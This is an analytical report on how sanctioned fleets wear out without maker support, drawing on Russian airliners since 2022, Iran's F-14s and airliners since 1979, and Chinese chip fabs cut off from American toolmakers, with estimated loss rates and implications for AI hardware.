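Estimates of the trade in aircraft parts differ. A Reuters investigation, carried by Cyprus Mail as *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023), found that at least $1.2 billion of parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found at least €1 billion since 2022, moved through a network of 360 companies, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Has Imported 1Bln Euros in Sanctioned Aircraft Parts Since 2022* (2025). Yle's data ran to September 2024 and covered about 4,000 shipments of parts for Boeing and Airbus jets only, according to Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts for Boeing and Airbus*.

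The Moscow Times' *Gabonese Firm Supplied $1.5Bln in Aircraft Parts to Russia in 2023* (2024) puts Russia's imports of aircraft parts at nearly $2 billion in 2023, of which $1.48 billion passed through one company registered in Gabon. The Insider gives a much lower figure of $43 million for engines and components in 2024, down from $152 million in 2021. Different customs categories probably explain much of the gap, and smugglers also have an incentive to misdescribe what they ship.

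A newer figure for parts from China alone is $961 million between March 2022 and February 2026, or about $240 million a year. It appears to come from a Bloomberg investigation published on 27 May 2026. Komersant Ukrainian's *Where did Russia source critical components for civil aviation in 2025?* credits Bloomberg with the wider findings, including that at least 30 companies exported parts to Russia in 2025. JBizNews' *Russia’s Airlines Keep Flying as Shadow Parts Network Beats Sanctions* attributes the $961 million to customs records from the firm Trade Data Monitor and says it is more than four times the pre-war level.

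Aeroflot pays two to three times the normal price for parts and cannot check what it gets, the engineer told The Insider. At those prices, a billion dollars buys what $330 million to $500 million would have bought before.

A single part can return a grounded aircraft to service. In November 2022, an idle Ural Airlines Airbus A320 received a navigation component made by the American company Northrop Grumman and worth more than $250,000. The jet was carrying passengers again a week later. Ural has imported more than 20 of these devices since the invasion of Ukraine, according to Reuters.

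Engines and whole aircraft also reach Russia. An Indian supplier sold engines to Rossiya for $23.6 million, despite contracts that forbade re-export to Russia. The Insider traced an Airbus A320 that left storage in Istanbul for Oman in April 2026 and appeared in Moscow a month later with a Russian registration.

### Overhaul, looser rules and other aircraft

Before 2022, Russian airlines sent jets abroad for heavy maintenance. Russia has since opened large maintenance centres in Arkhangelsk, Moscow and St Petersburg, and a Boeing 737 pilot told The Insider that they can do every kind of work except engine repair. This is consistent with the repeated engine trouble in the tally. Russian companies have tried having engines repaired in Iran, with limited success, though Iranian workshops do repair landing gear for them.

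Russian substitutes for Western navigation data arrived faster. Western suppliers kept sending navigation charts for about a month after Boeing and Airbus left. Crews then flew with suitcases of paper charts until Russian tablet apps appeared six months to a year later. The apps contained errors at first, and one former pilot said a crew relying on them could have ended up in the wrong place. The 737 pilot says they now work.

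Airlines also changed their rules on minimum equipment lists, which set out the faults with which an airliner may still fly. Aeroflot rewrote its internal documents to accept many faults that once kept a jet on the ground. The old rules let a jet fly for up to ten days with an expired navigation database, but by 2025 the databases had been out of date for three years. Aeroflot also ran short of brakes, which last about two months on a busy jet, so it told pilots to brake gently and turn off at the far end of the runway. This reduces brake wear but raises the risk of overrunning the runway.

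Replacement aircraft have helped much less. In three years of war Russian factories delivered five airliners, against a plan for more than 1,000 by 2030. The MC-21, meant to succeed the short-haul Airbuses and Boeings, gained about six tonnes when its designers replaced Western components with Russian ones. Lenta.ru's *Российские авиакомпании приземлили почти пятую часть парка* (2026) reports that the industry minister hopes to complete the MC-21's certification by the end of 2027. In the meantime, airlines have been taking old Tupolevs, Ilyushins, Antonovs and Boeings out of storage.

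Russia has also looked for aircraft abroad. Kazakhstan, Qatar, Kuwait and Ethiopia refused to lease it any, according to RBC-Ukraine. In September 2026 Russia's transport minister said that Vietnam was considering a proposal to lease Russia airliners with crews and maintenance. According to Pressorg24's *Из-за дефицита Россия попросила Вьетнам предоставить ей самолёты вместе с экипажами*, the minister's stated reason was that air travel between the two countries had nearly tripled in a year. Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as illegally re-registered Western fleet falls apart* (2026) points out that the jets would be Airbuses or Boeings, so the deal would expose Vietnamese carriers to American sanctions.

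### The safety record

Rising malfunctions suggest that Russian airlines have maintained the size of their working fleets by flying aircraft they would once have grounded. The exiled newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe found more than 200 civil aircraft malfunctions in 2024, up from fewer than 90 in 2021. Almost half of the 2024 cases involved engines or landing gear.

*Incidents Involving Russian Airliners Quadruple in 2025* reports that the same newspaper counted more than 800 malfunctions that led to cancelled flights or emergency landings from January to late November 2025, about four times as many as a year earlier.

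The rise in reported incidents up to 2024 is believable. The jump in 2025 is harder to accept, because the counts of working aircraft changed much more slowly. The 2025 figure comes from a channel that collects incident reports, and better reporting would raise it even if the aircraft were no worse. The totals also aren't adjusted for the number of flights. Other errors would make the totals too low, since airlines have reasons to keep quiet about incidents, and a researcher at the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab does not rule out that the true problem is larger than reported.

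Some of the added danger has causes other than the shortage of spare parts. Crews have switched off collision warnings because GPS signals were jammed or faked. A cyberattack in July 2025 wiped Aeroflot's records of where its parts came from and how much life they had left, and staff have been rebuilding those records from handwritten logs.

### How fast the fleet is wearing out

Kommersant's tally allows a rough estimate of the yearly loss. The rates below are a calculation from its counts, and Kommersant did not publish them. Suppose that the share of aircraft able to fly was normal in late February 2022 and then fell at a constant rate for four and a third years. The rate is

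−ln(share flying now ÷ normal share) ÷ 4.33

Across all 11 airlines, 80.7 percent of aircraft were flying. If 90 percent is normal, the fleet has lost about 2.5 percent a year beyond ordinary downtime. On the same assumption, airlines outside the Aeroflot group have lost 5.4 percent a year.

The results depend heavily on the choice of 90 percent. The tally lists none of the ordinary short-haul jets at Aeroflot and Pobeda as idle, although some must have been in a hangar that day. It therefore probably doesn't count short maintenance stops as idleness, and the right allowance for normal idleness may be well under 10 percent. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which every idle jet counts as a loss.

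| Group | Share flying | Yearly loss if 10% idle is normal | Yearly loss if 0% idle is normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 airlines | 81% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Aeroflot group | 89% | 0.2% | 2.6% |
| Outside the Aeroflot group | 71% | 5.4% | 7.9% |
| All 11, leaving out idle A320neos | 86% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Outside the Aeroflot group, leaving out idle A320neos | 82% | 2.2% | 4.6% |

None of these rates includes aircraft that airlines have withdrawn for good. Excluding the 77 impounded jets, the fleet shrank by about 2 percent a year up to early 2025. Adding that to 2.5 percent gives a total loss of 4 to 5 percent a year. Some of the withdrawn aircraft would have been retired anyway, so this estimate is probably a little high.

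The A320neo losses are the hardest to interpret because some of the Russian jets would have stopped flying even without sanctions. Pratt & Whitney disclosed in 2023 that contaminated metal powder had gone into parts of its engine for this family, and airlines around the world had to ground hundreds of jets for inspection. Russian airlines, unlike others, couldn't send the engines back to the manufacturer and wait. The loss of three quarters of their A320neos, which were among their newest jets, in a little over four years corresponds to about 33 percent a year. This is the clearest case in the Russian fleet of a common-cause failure that smuggling and local workshops could not fix.

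Azur Air distorts the rate for the smaller airlines in another way. Its 17 idle jets are nearly a fifth of all idle jets outside the Aeroflot group, and they stopped flying after Rosaviatsiya inspected the airline and found serious engine problems. The engines may have been deteriorating for years. If the inspection had been laxer, the jets would have kept flying and the loss rate would have been lower.

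Leakage has the opposite effect, and it is the larger problem for anyone applying these rates elsewhere. The rates come from a fleet that still received hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of parts a year, perhaps more than a billion. A fleet that received none would shrink faster, but estimating how much faster would require knowing how many aircraft those parts kept in service.

Official figures from both sides should be treated with caution, because Rosaviatsiya has an interest in showing that the situation is under control and Ukraine's government has an interest in showing that sanctions work. Several of the outlets that pass on these numbers are also Ukrainian. RBC-Ukraine, reporting on the intelligence service's forecast, said Russia had 1,500 to 1,800 Western-made civil aircraft at the start of 2022. That is up to twice Dagaeva's figure, and a higher starting point makes any later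 count look like a steeper fall. The flight-tracking tally is the best check on both sides' figures because other people can repeat it.

There is also little reason to expect a constant rate. People in the industry told Kommersant that 19 percent was a fair result for a fifth year under sanctions, but they expect losses to speed up from 2027 as aircraft, especially the Superjets, age and use up their permitted hours. Four years may be too short to see wear-out in a fleet that was fairly young when the ban began, so Iran's much longer embargo is a useful comparison.

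## Iranian aircraft since 1979

Iran has flown American-built aircraft without lawful American support since its revolution in 1979, about ten times as long as Russia has. All of its F-14 fighters arrived before that support ended, so their number could only fall. The mix of airliners has changed over time because Iranian airlines kept acquiring second-hand aircraft abroad.

### The F-14s

The shah's government ordered 80 F-14s, and 79 had arrived when the revolution drove the shah into exile, according to Trench Art's *Iran Worked Hard to Keep Its F-14s*. The Space Review notes that the order also covered spare parts and replacement engines for ten years, so Iran had an unusually large stock when the embargo began.

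Iran's air force lost most of its skilled people almost immediately after the revolution. The American technicians went home, and many of the Iranian pilots and technicians who had trained in the United States fled. The new government jailed or executed others. The government had so little use for the jets that it discussed selling them back.

The government changed its mind when Iraq invaded in September 1980. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, interviewed for Michigan Public's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026), says the Iranians quickly made the F-14s fully operational without the Americans. Pilots whom the government had purged came back to train new ones. The fleet could fly without the manufacturer's engineers, but the jets flew very long wartime patrols, and Nadimi says Iran used up its large stock of parts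 very quickly. Parts meant to last ten years in peacetime would last little more than three if the aircraft flew three times as much.

American wartime estimates put the number of operational jets at 15 to 20, and sometimes below ten. Nadimi now puts it at 20 to 30. The best single check is a flypast over Tehran in February 1985, for which the air force assembled 25 jets. It may have spent weeks preparing them for that one day, but the flypast suggests that the American estimate was too low by about a third.

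| Date | F-14s thought able to fly | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| February 1979 | Up to 79 | Deliveries |
| 1980–88 | 15 to 20, at times under 10 | American estimate |
| 1980–88 | 20 to 30 | Nadimi |
| February 1985 | At least 25 | Flypast |
| 2000 | Under 20 | Outside estimate |
| Early 2026 | About 10 | Tom Cooper, an Austrian military aviation analyst |

Western observers also underrated Iran's F-14s. They once credited them with about four kills in the war, while some later estimates exceed 160. Nobody has reconciled the two figures, but even a fraction of the higher one would mean that the radars and missiles worked for years after the Americans left.

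### Two rates of decline

By the formula used above for Russia, Iran lost F-14s at a rate of 19 percent a year between February 1979 and February 1985, as the count fell from 79 to 25. The rate was only 2 percent a year from then until early 2026, when about ten remained.

Iran's F-14 fleet shrank by an average of 4.4 percent a year over the full 47 years, but it shrank faster at first and more slowly later. At the average rate, 61 jets would still have been flying in 1985, more than actually were. If the early rate had continued after 1985, Iran would have been down to its last F-14 by about 2002.

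Both rates are rough. If Iran had all 79 jets working when Iraq invaded, the early decline took four and a half years instead of six, and the rate was 26 percent. The later rate depends on Cooper's figure of ten, which is one analyst's judgement. Five working jets in 2026 would make that rate 3.9 percent, and fifteen would make it 1.2 percent.

Combat explains little of the early decline. The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force* counts eight F-14s lost during the war with Iraq, the last of them reportedly flown to Iraq by a defecting crew. Excluding all eight from the starting fleet lowers the rate of decline from 19 to 17 percent. Iran counts 12 losses, reportedly all from engine failure, which would make them attrition rather than combat losses.

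The early drop in the number of working aircraft was also partly deliberate. Nadimi describes how the air force turned many of its jets into "hangar queens", which were stripped for parts to keep the rest flying. With 25 F-14s flying and about 50 parked, each working jet had about two others to supply it with parts. A fleet managed this way shrinks quickly at first, because mechanics strip jets that lack only a part or two, and then slowly until the parked jets run out of usable parts. Peace after 1988 must also have slowed the decline, since an air force can fly its fighters as little as it likes in peacetime.

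### Smuggled and home-made parts

Parts taken from donor jets would hardly have lasted four decades on their own. The United States government supplied some parts during the secret arms sales of the Iran-Contra affair. Jalopnik's *Iran Was The Last Country Flying The F-14 Tomcat, Here's Why* reports that for a time dealers could also easily buy surplus parts from the government and resell them to Iran. Other parts were stolen, and in 1985 American investigators arrested eight people over F-14 parts taken from the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

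One smuggling case shows how small the trade could be. In 1998 a parts vendor in San Diego told customs officials that a company called Multicore had asked the price of air intake seals that fit only the F-14. Bank records showed that Multicore had made 399 payments to military parts brokers since 1995, worth $2.26 million, according to The EurAsian Times. That averages less than $6,000 a payment and well under a million dollars a year. Multicore was one of several suppliers, and some of what it bought may not have been for F-14s. Still, a modest flow of cheap parts does a lot to keep a fleet of under 20 aircraft flying, as the leakage formula predicts.

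When the United States retired its last F-14s in 2006, it had them shredded to keep their parts from reaching Iran, instead of storing them in the desert as it normally would. No other country had ever flown the type, so Iran lost its main outside source of parts, but it kept its own F-14s flying for another twenty years.

The contribution of local manufacture is the hardest to measure. Iran started what it called a "self-sufficiency jihad" to copy and produce key components. After the air force had fired almost all of its long-range Phoenix missiles, Iranian engineers also adapted the American Hawk, a ground-launched missile, for use by aircraft. An F-14 without the Phoenix could still fly but had lost much of its value, so counts of airworthy jets overstate how much of the original force survived.

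### Airliners

Most counts of Iran's airliners come from people with an interest in the answer. Tasnim's *Iran to Increase Civil Air Fleet to 500 Planes by 2025*, Financial Tribune's *Severe Shortage of Airplanes as Sanctions Prevent Fleet Renewal* and Iran Daily's *Iranian aviation fleet more than doubled in three years* use figures from heads of the civil aviation regulator, who had progress to report. Israel Hayom's *Half of Iran's civilian aircraft grounded due to shortage of spare parts* (2021) and Yeni Şafak's *Iran says over 20 passenger planes damaged in US-Israeli attacks* use figures from the airlines' association, which wants help for its members. Iran International's *Half Of Iran’s Passenger Planes Not Operational Due To Sanctions* (2022) uses figures from a travel-trade official who was explaining a shortage of tickets.

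| Date | Airliners in Iran | Working | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2012 | Over 243 | Not given | Tasnim |
| August 2021 | Not given | Under 100 | Iran Daily |
| December 2021 | Not given | Over 170 idle | Israel Hayom |
| September 2022 | About 340 | 120 to 130 | Iran International |
| Early 2020s | 335 | 175 | Financial Tribune |
| About 2024 | Not given | Over 200 | Iran Daily |
| Early 2026, before the war | 250 to 300 | 150 | Yeni Şafak |

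From 2021 to early 2026, roughly half of Iran's airliners were probably out of use at any time. Taken as one series, the figures in the table would mean that the working fleet doubled in three years and then shrank by a quarter in under two, both of which are unlikely. The low figure for August 2021 dates from the pandemic, when airlines everywhere had parked aircraft. The government that the official served also took office that month. The shortage began well before 2021. In 2014, a deputy minister spoke of more than 100 grounded aircraft.

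The fleet's average age suggests that few aircraft were added. It was 23 years shortly before sanctions were lifted, according to AviTrader's *Lifting of sanctions will see Iran purchase 80-90 aircraft per annum*, and 28 in August 2021, about five and a half years later. A fleet with no additions or retirements ages one year per year, and Iran's aged almost that fast.

The 2015 nuclear deal made it possible for Iran to buy aircraft lawfully, and Iranian officials planned to buy 80 to 90 a year from Boeing and Airbus. Iran received only three Airbuses and 13 turboprops from the Franco-Italian maker ATR before the US Treasury cancelled the export licences (ch-aviation, *Washington orders suppliers to axe Iran aircraft contracts*).

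The new aircraft did worse than the old ones. Within a few years almost all the ATRs had stopped flying, and the regulator's head complained to Iranian media that the maker had not even provided maintenance manuals, "let alone parts". Iranian mechanics had spent decades learning to maintain old Boeings and Airbuses and had plenty of parked ones to strip for parts, but they had neither advantage with the ATRs. Russia's A320neos, also among the newest jets in their fleet, were likewise the first to stop flying. Two cases are not many, but they suggest that the age of a design matters as well as the age of the machine, because technicians know a type better the longer it has been in their country.

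Iran has become much better at repairing its older types of aircraft itself. By the early 2020s it was sending no aircraft abroad for maintenance. The Iranian airline Qeshm Air had been taking parts from an Airbus A320, then spent more than six months and about $4 million rebuilding it, replacing over 2,200 parts. The engineering group MAPNA says it can now repair the CFM56, the engine of many A320s and Boeing 737s. If true, this could matter a good deal, because engines were the worst shortage in 2021.

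Iran also imports whole aircraft despite the restrictions. Its regulator announced 11 more in October 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran adds 11 aircraft to civil aviation fleet* (2025). Similar imports may explain why the fleet's reported average age fell to 26.5 years by about 2024, when an unchanged fleet would have averaged 31.

They also make a true loss rate impossible to calculate, because the starting fleet keeps changing. Guessing how long the average airliner had been in Iran gives a crude range. If 175 of 335 were working after 20 years, the loss is about 3 percent a year. If 125 of 340 were working after ten years, it is 10 percent. As in the Russian tally, the totals omit scrapped aircraft, which lowers the estimated loss rate, but count jets in for routine work as losses, which raises it. The Russian estimate of 4 to 5 percent falls inside the range, but the range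 is so wide that this is weak evidence of agreement.

The rate of wear is even harder to estimate from crashes, partly because some of the worst involved aircraft that Iran used as substitutes for Western ones. The regulator banned the Soviet-designed Tupolev Tu-154 in 2011 because of several disasters. Iran also assembled a Ukrainian turboprop, the An-140, from kits. One crashed after take-off from Tehran in August 2014, reportedly after an engine failed, killing most of the 48 people on board, and the regulator grounded the rest.

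### The wars of 2025 and 2026, and the MD grounding

Jalopnik reports that Israeli drones destroyed two F-14s in June 2025, and Israel said it destroyed several more in March 2026. Cooper doubts part of the second claim because some targets in the Israeli footage were wooden decoys that had stood in the same place for years. Counts of Iran's F-14s after early 2026 are weak evidence about wear because they also reflect war losses.

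Accounts of the war's effect on airliners differ more. The airlines' association first said that the war had put 60 passenger aircraft out of service, according to Bernama's *Iranian Airlines Say 60 Passenger Aircraft Out Of Service Due To War* (2026). Its chief then said that no more than 20 had suffered major damage and that the working fleet had fallen from 150 to 130. In August the transport minister gave a figure of about 100. Travel Extra's *Iran lost 100 civilian aircraft during 40-day war* (2026) reports that only eight of those had been flying and that airlines were using the other 92 for engines and parts. Ajel News' *Iranian transport minister says war damaged 100 planes, 140 ships* (2026) instead reports him as saying that the war damaged about 100 and completely destroyed eight.

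If the first version is right, the war destroyed few working airliners but much of the parts supply. Iran had between 100 and 150 idle aircraft before the war, so 92 would be most of them. The effect on the working fleet would appear over the following years, as mechanics had fewer idle jets to take parts from, and it would look like faster wear.

In October, Iran withdrew 41 McDonnell Douglas airliners over possible engine defects, according to *Sicherheitsbedenken* (2026), a report on the German aviation site airliners.de. If all 41 had been flying, they made up nearly a third of the working fleet. At least one Iranian airline had bought jets of this make to replace its banned Tupolevs. The regulator's head said that no McDonnell Douglas jet may now fly until every required safety directive has been carried out in full, as عسگری (2026) reports in *اعلام جزئیات توقف عملیات پروازی هواپیماهایMD*.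 The same official said the regulator had kept the type under stricter rules for about three and a half years. Airlines had therefore managed this known common-cause failure for years before the regulator decided they no longer could.

Sanctions only partly explain these numbers. In *Irans Flottenkrise*, Mina (2026) argues that Iran's own decisions helped cause the fleet crisis, while also reporting that Washington has sanctioned 27 more Iranian airlines and, for the first time, foreign suppliers and middlemen.

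### How far the Iranian record applies to AI hardware

Iran shows that a determined owner can keep part of a small, valued fleet working for more than forty years. Keeping part of an AI cluster working that long would be worth much less. A fighter is useful by itself, so 25 of Iran's 79 F-14s could still guard a city, but a cluster with a third of its GPUs left takes about three times as long to train the same model. AI chips also fall behind in a few years, while the F-14 took decades to become so outdated. A former American F-14 officer told Michigan Public that the jet "would have no chance" against modern fighters.

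A former head of the airlines' association told an Iranian newspaper that the country's working airliners fly three to four hours a day, and that some cannot fly again after a single round trip. A GPU in a busy cluster runs day and night, so in one year it accumulates about as many operating hours as one of these airliners does in seven. A cluster's owner could also rest the hardware, but would lose computing time.

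## Chipmaking tools in China when their makers stop servicing them

Chip factories depend on their suppliers' engineers every day, so losing that support should hurt a chip factory sooner than it would hurt an airline. These factories, called fabs, make chips by adding thin layers of material to silicon wafers, printing patterns on them and etching part of the material away. An advanced chip can need hundreds of these cycles (Fuller 2023, *Tech War or Phony War?*). American toolmakers pulled their staff out of one Chinese memory-chip company in 2018 and another in 2022. ASML still services its machines in China, but the MATCH Act could stop it. How well Chinese fabs cope without servicing also matters to any Chinese AI cluster under sanctions, because those fabs would have to make its replacement chips.

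### What a scanner needs

Most of the argument concerns immersion scanners, lithography machines that shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water to print a sharper image. ASML has never shipped its more advanced extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*), so Chinese fabs print their most advanced chips on immersion scanners.

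The light source wears out fastest. A laser produces the light by sending electrical discharges through a chamber of gas, and each discharge slightly erodes the chamber's electrodes. A modern source fires about 6,000 pulses a second while the scanner is exposing a wafer. If it fires a quarter of the time, a chamber rated for 47 billion pulses would last about a year. Fabs also have to refresh the gas and replace some of the laser's optics.

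Other parts wear more slowly. Each wafer rests on a bed of tiny pins, and as these wear down, wafers lie less flat and parts of the image go out of focus. The water leaves residue that technicians must clean off, and cables and hoses wear as they flex with the moving stage that carries the wafer. The main lens, the frame and the magnets that drive the stage hardly wear. A cut-off fab therefore seldom needs to replace them, which helps because they are among the hardest parts to copy.

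Much of the servicing work is calibration rather than replacing parts. Each layer of a chip has to line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, an alignment engineers call overlay. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* explains that the accuracy of the wafer stage affects vibration and thermal drift as well as position, so overlay gets worse as the stage ages. Engineers measure the errors and load corrections into the machine's software, and must repeat this after fitting any major part. A technician who fits a new laser without the maker's calibration software might not be able to restore the machine's accuracy.

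Advanced tools also send operating data to the maker's support staff, according to *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. A fab that loses this support can compare a faulty machine only with the few similar ones it owns, instead of the many whose data the maker receives.

### What etching and deposition tools need

Etching tools remove material from the wafer, usually with plasma, an electrically charged gas. Deposition tools add thin films to it. Both work inside a vacuum chamber, and the plasma also erodes the chamber, while the film also coats it.

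In an etching tool, a ring around the wafer keeps the plasma uniform at the edge. The plasma eats the ring away, and the outermost chips on each wafer then start to fail. In a deposition tool, film builds up on the walls until flakes fall onto the wafers. Technicians regularly open the chamber to clean it and to change rings, liners and seals, then run test wafers to check that the tool's results haven't changed. Pumps, robots and the radio-frequency generators that power the plasma last much longer. Patel and colleagues include these generators among fewer than 100 critical components whose export they want to restrict.

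The fast-wearing parts of an etching tool are mostly shaped pieces of silicon, quartz or ceramic, which a good workshop can machine. Its slow-wearing parts are electronics and pumps with many industrial uses. An etching tool is therefore probably easier than a scanner to keep running without its maker, although getting the process right after each change of parts still takes skill.

Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban* describes how companies such as the American toolmaker Applied Materials send employees to customers' plants to help fine-tune the manufacturing process. A fab that loses this help, which is separate from repair, can keep making its current chips but has more trouble introducing new ones.

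### Why yield falls before tools stop

A worn tool usually keeps processing wafers, but less accurately, and small losses compound over many steps. Suppose a chip goes through 60 critical steps and each step spoils half a percent of the chips. The yield, or share of chips that work, is 0.995⁶⁰, or 74 percent. If wear doubles the loss at each step to one percent, the yield falls to 55 percent, and the fab makes about a quarter fewer working chips even though all its tools still run.

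Chinese fabs are especially exposed to this because, without EUV machines, they print the finest layers by exposing the wafer several times, and each extra exposure can be misaligned. Fuller adds that inspection and measuring tools, which check that each step stays within its limits, directly affect yield. Chinese toolmakers had made very little progress on these by 2023. A fab whose measuring tools drift may not find out what is going wrong until it tests finished chips.

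The working fraction can therefore be misleading for a fab. Output depends on three numbers multiplied together:

good chips = working machines × wafers per machine × good chips per wafer

If a fab loses 10 percent of its machines, the rest run 10 percent slower, and yield drops from 60 to 45 percent, then its output of working chips falls to 61 percent of its old level. An estimate based only on the number of machines would put output at 90 percent.

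A fab can partly offset the wear on its scanners because some layers of a chip need less accuracy than others. It can keep its best scanners for the finest layers and move worn ones to coarser layers or older kinds of chip. A government that cared mostly about AI chips could protect their production for a long time this way, and the makers of ordinary chips would bear the losses.

### Jinhua and YMTC

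Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company preparing to mass-produce memory chips. In October 2018 the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, which bars listed companies from receiving American technology without a licence. Engineers from its American suppliers left within days, and production stalled.

Jinhua's failure is poor evidence of how fast installed tools wear out without servicing, though it is sometimes taken as proof that no fab can survive without American toolmakers. The company had almost no production when the toolmakers left. New tools take months to install and tune, and a fab needs the maker's engineers most during that period. Jinhua also lost its Taiwanese partner UMC, which had been developing the manufacturing process with it, so it might have failed even if the toolmakers had stayed.

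Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) is a better test because its production lines were already running. It makes flash memory, which stores data in stacked layers of cells. In October 2022 the United States restricted equipment for making flash memory with 128 or more layers and forbade American citizens to help produce such memory without a licence. Within a week, the three main American toolmakers, Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, began withdrawing their staff from YMTC. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that YMTC could probably keep some lines running on stockpiled components.

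Anton Shilov was more pessimistic in Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC*. YMTC had tried to buy all the equipment and spare parts it could in the preceding weeks, but it no longer had suppliers' engineers to install them. Shilov predicted that if YMTC's own staff could not fix the tools, the company would sooner or later have to reduce or even stop production of its main type of flash memory. He also doubted that YMTC could get the right tools for the chip it was then preparing, which had about 200 layers.

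TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a 232-layer YMTC chip on sale in late 2022 and one with about 270 layers in early 2025. YMTC probably made the earlier chip on lines that the toolmakers had helped set up, but the later one appeared more than two years after they left. In April 2026 American legislators named YMTC's fabs among those they most wanted to cut off, which suggests the fabs were still running.

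Layer counts show what a company can make, not how much, and YMTC might have grown faster with American help. But nothing like the shutdown Shilov feared has happened in four years.

### SMIC

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, has been on the Entity List since 2020. Fuller notes that the listing restricted SMIC's purchases of tools for 10-nanometre chips and below even before the wider rules of October 2022. The industry labels generations of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips.

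In 2023 SMIC nevertheless made a 7-nanometre processor for Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. Patel and colleagues report that SMIC had processed tens of thousands of wafers of the main chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor by October 2024. At the end of 2025 TechInsights found a Huawei phone chip made with a newer SMIC process. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that Chinese fabs were still making Ascend chips on DUV machines in October 2026.

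Overall output grew as well. SMIC reported revenue of $7.3 billion in 2022, $6.3 billion in 2023, $8.0 billion in 2024 and more than $9 billion in 2025. The dip in 2023 coincided with a slump in the whole chip industry. Most of the revenue comes from older chips, so even a fairly large fall in advanced production would not be obvious from the totals.

Patel and colleagues report rumours that SMIC's yields on advanced chips were poor, and say its advanced fabs would not be economically viable without subsidies. Both a lack of servicing and making 7-nanometre chips without EUV machines would lower yields, so we can't tell from the rumours whether a lack of servicing was a cause.

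| | Jinhua | YMTC | SMIC's advanced fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| American servicing lost | October 2018 | October 2022 | October 2022, in part |
| State of the lines | Not yet in mass production | Running | Running |
| Dutch and Japanese servicing | Little to service | Still allowed | Still allowed |
| Result | Production stalled | About 270 layers by early 2025 | 7-nanometre chips in 2023, a newer process by 2025 |

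### Why YMTC and SMIC survived

Fuller attributes what happened at SMIC to loose American licensing, and calls the Mate 60 Pro chip a direct result of it. According to a source close to American equipment makers, the Commerce Department approved many applications in the year after October 2022 with little regard for its own technical standards. Sales by Applied Materials and Lam in China fell for most of three quarters and then jumped in the third quarter of 2023, which is consistent with Fuller's explanation.

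It fits YMTC less well. The department was supposed to refuse applications to supply YMTC by default. Patel and colleagues quote Lam's finance chief, who told investors that a flash-memory customer in China, perhaps Lam's largest, "went away in '23". The customer was almost certainly YMTC. If so, YMTC got very little from Lam, which had supplied 46 percent of YMTC's etching equipment in 2021. Some American parts may still have reached YMTC through others, since the finance chief was describing Lam's direct business.

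Stockpiles must have helped in the first year or so. Nobody outside YMTC knows how many parts it bought, but a stockpile built in a few weeks could hardly supply fast-wearing parts for four years. It could supply slow-wearing parts for that long, because a fab needs so few of them.

Chinese substitutes were too scarce to explain the early survival. By Fuller's figures, Chinese companies supplied about 21 percent of YMTC's new etching equipment in 2021 and 10 percent of its deposition equipment. Their share may have grown since. In a September 2023 marketing presentation, the Chinese toolmaker AMEC claimed that it would be able to provide 90 percent of the etching equipment YMTC needed, but this depended on tests that its tools had not yet passed. Making rings and seals for an American tool is much easier than replacing the tool, so substitute parts probably arrived sooner than substitute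 machines.

Local engineers are probably part of the answer for both companies. The American rules applied to American citizens and firms, while most of the field engineers in China were Chinese. Patel and colleagues found that Lam could not export a certain etching chamber to China from its American factories, but could sell the same chamber from Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab if no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Non-Americans could therefore lawfully service American-designed tools.

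Restricted fabs could also get spare parts through neighbouring fabs that are not restricted. Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. The United States had put one building on the Entity List, while the other could import tools for making older chips. Huawei has set up a network of fabs in a similar way, and Patel and colleagues estimated that it would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024.

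Japanese and Dutch companies kept supplying both chipmakers, which may matter more than anything else. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that sales by non-American toolmakers to restricted Chinese companies were only slightly lower in early 2025 than in 2024. YMTC's record is good evidence that a fab can keep running for at least four years without most of its American engineers, but neither company has ever had to do without ASML.

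### ASML stayed

ASML is allowed to do basic maintenance in China but not upgrades that significantly improve a machine, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times. Some fabs have arranged their own upgrades. They buy second-hand wafer stages, sensors and optical parts, some from machines dismantled abroad, and hire independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, to install them.

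These upgrades suggest that China already has people who can work on the most delicate parts of a scanner. But ASML was still servicing the rest of the machine, and a ban would take away that help.

In August 2024, Bloomberg reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Dutch government was expected not to renew some of ASML's licences when they expired at the end of the year (relayed in van Gerven, 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in*). These licences allowed ASML to maintain its best immersion machines in China and supply spare parts for them. Press coverage of the plan predicted that some of the machines could become inoperable from 2025.

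The cut-off never came, and in April 2026 the Dutch government, unlike the United States, still allowed servicing and repair in China, according to *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026). The prediction was therefore never tested, and the machines' continued operation in 2025 is no evidence that they can run without ASML.

### The MATCH Act

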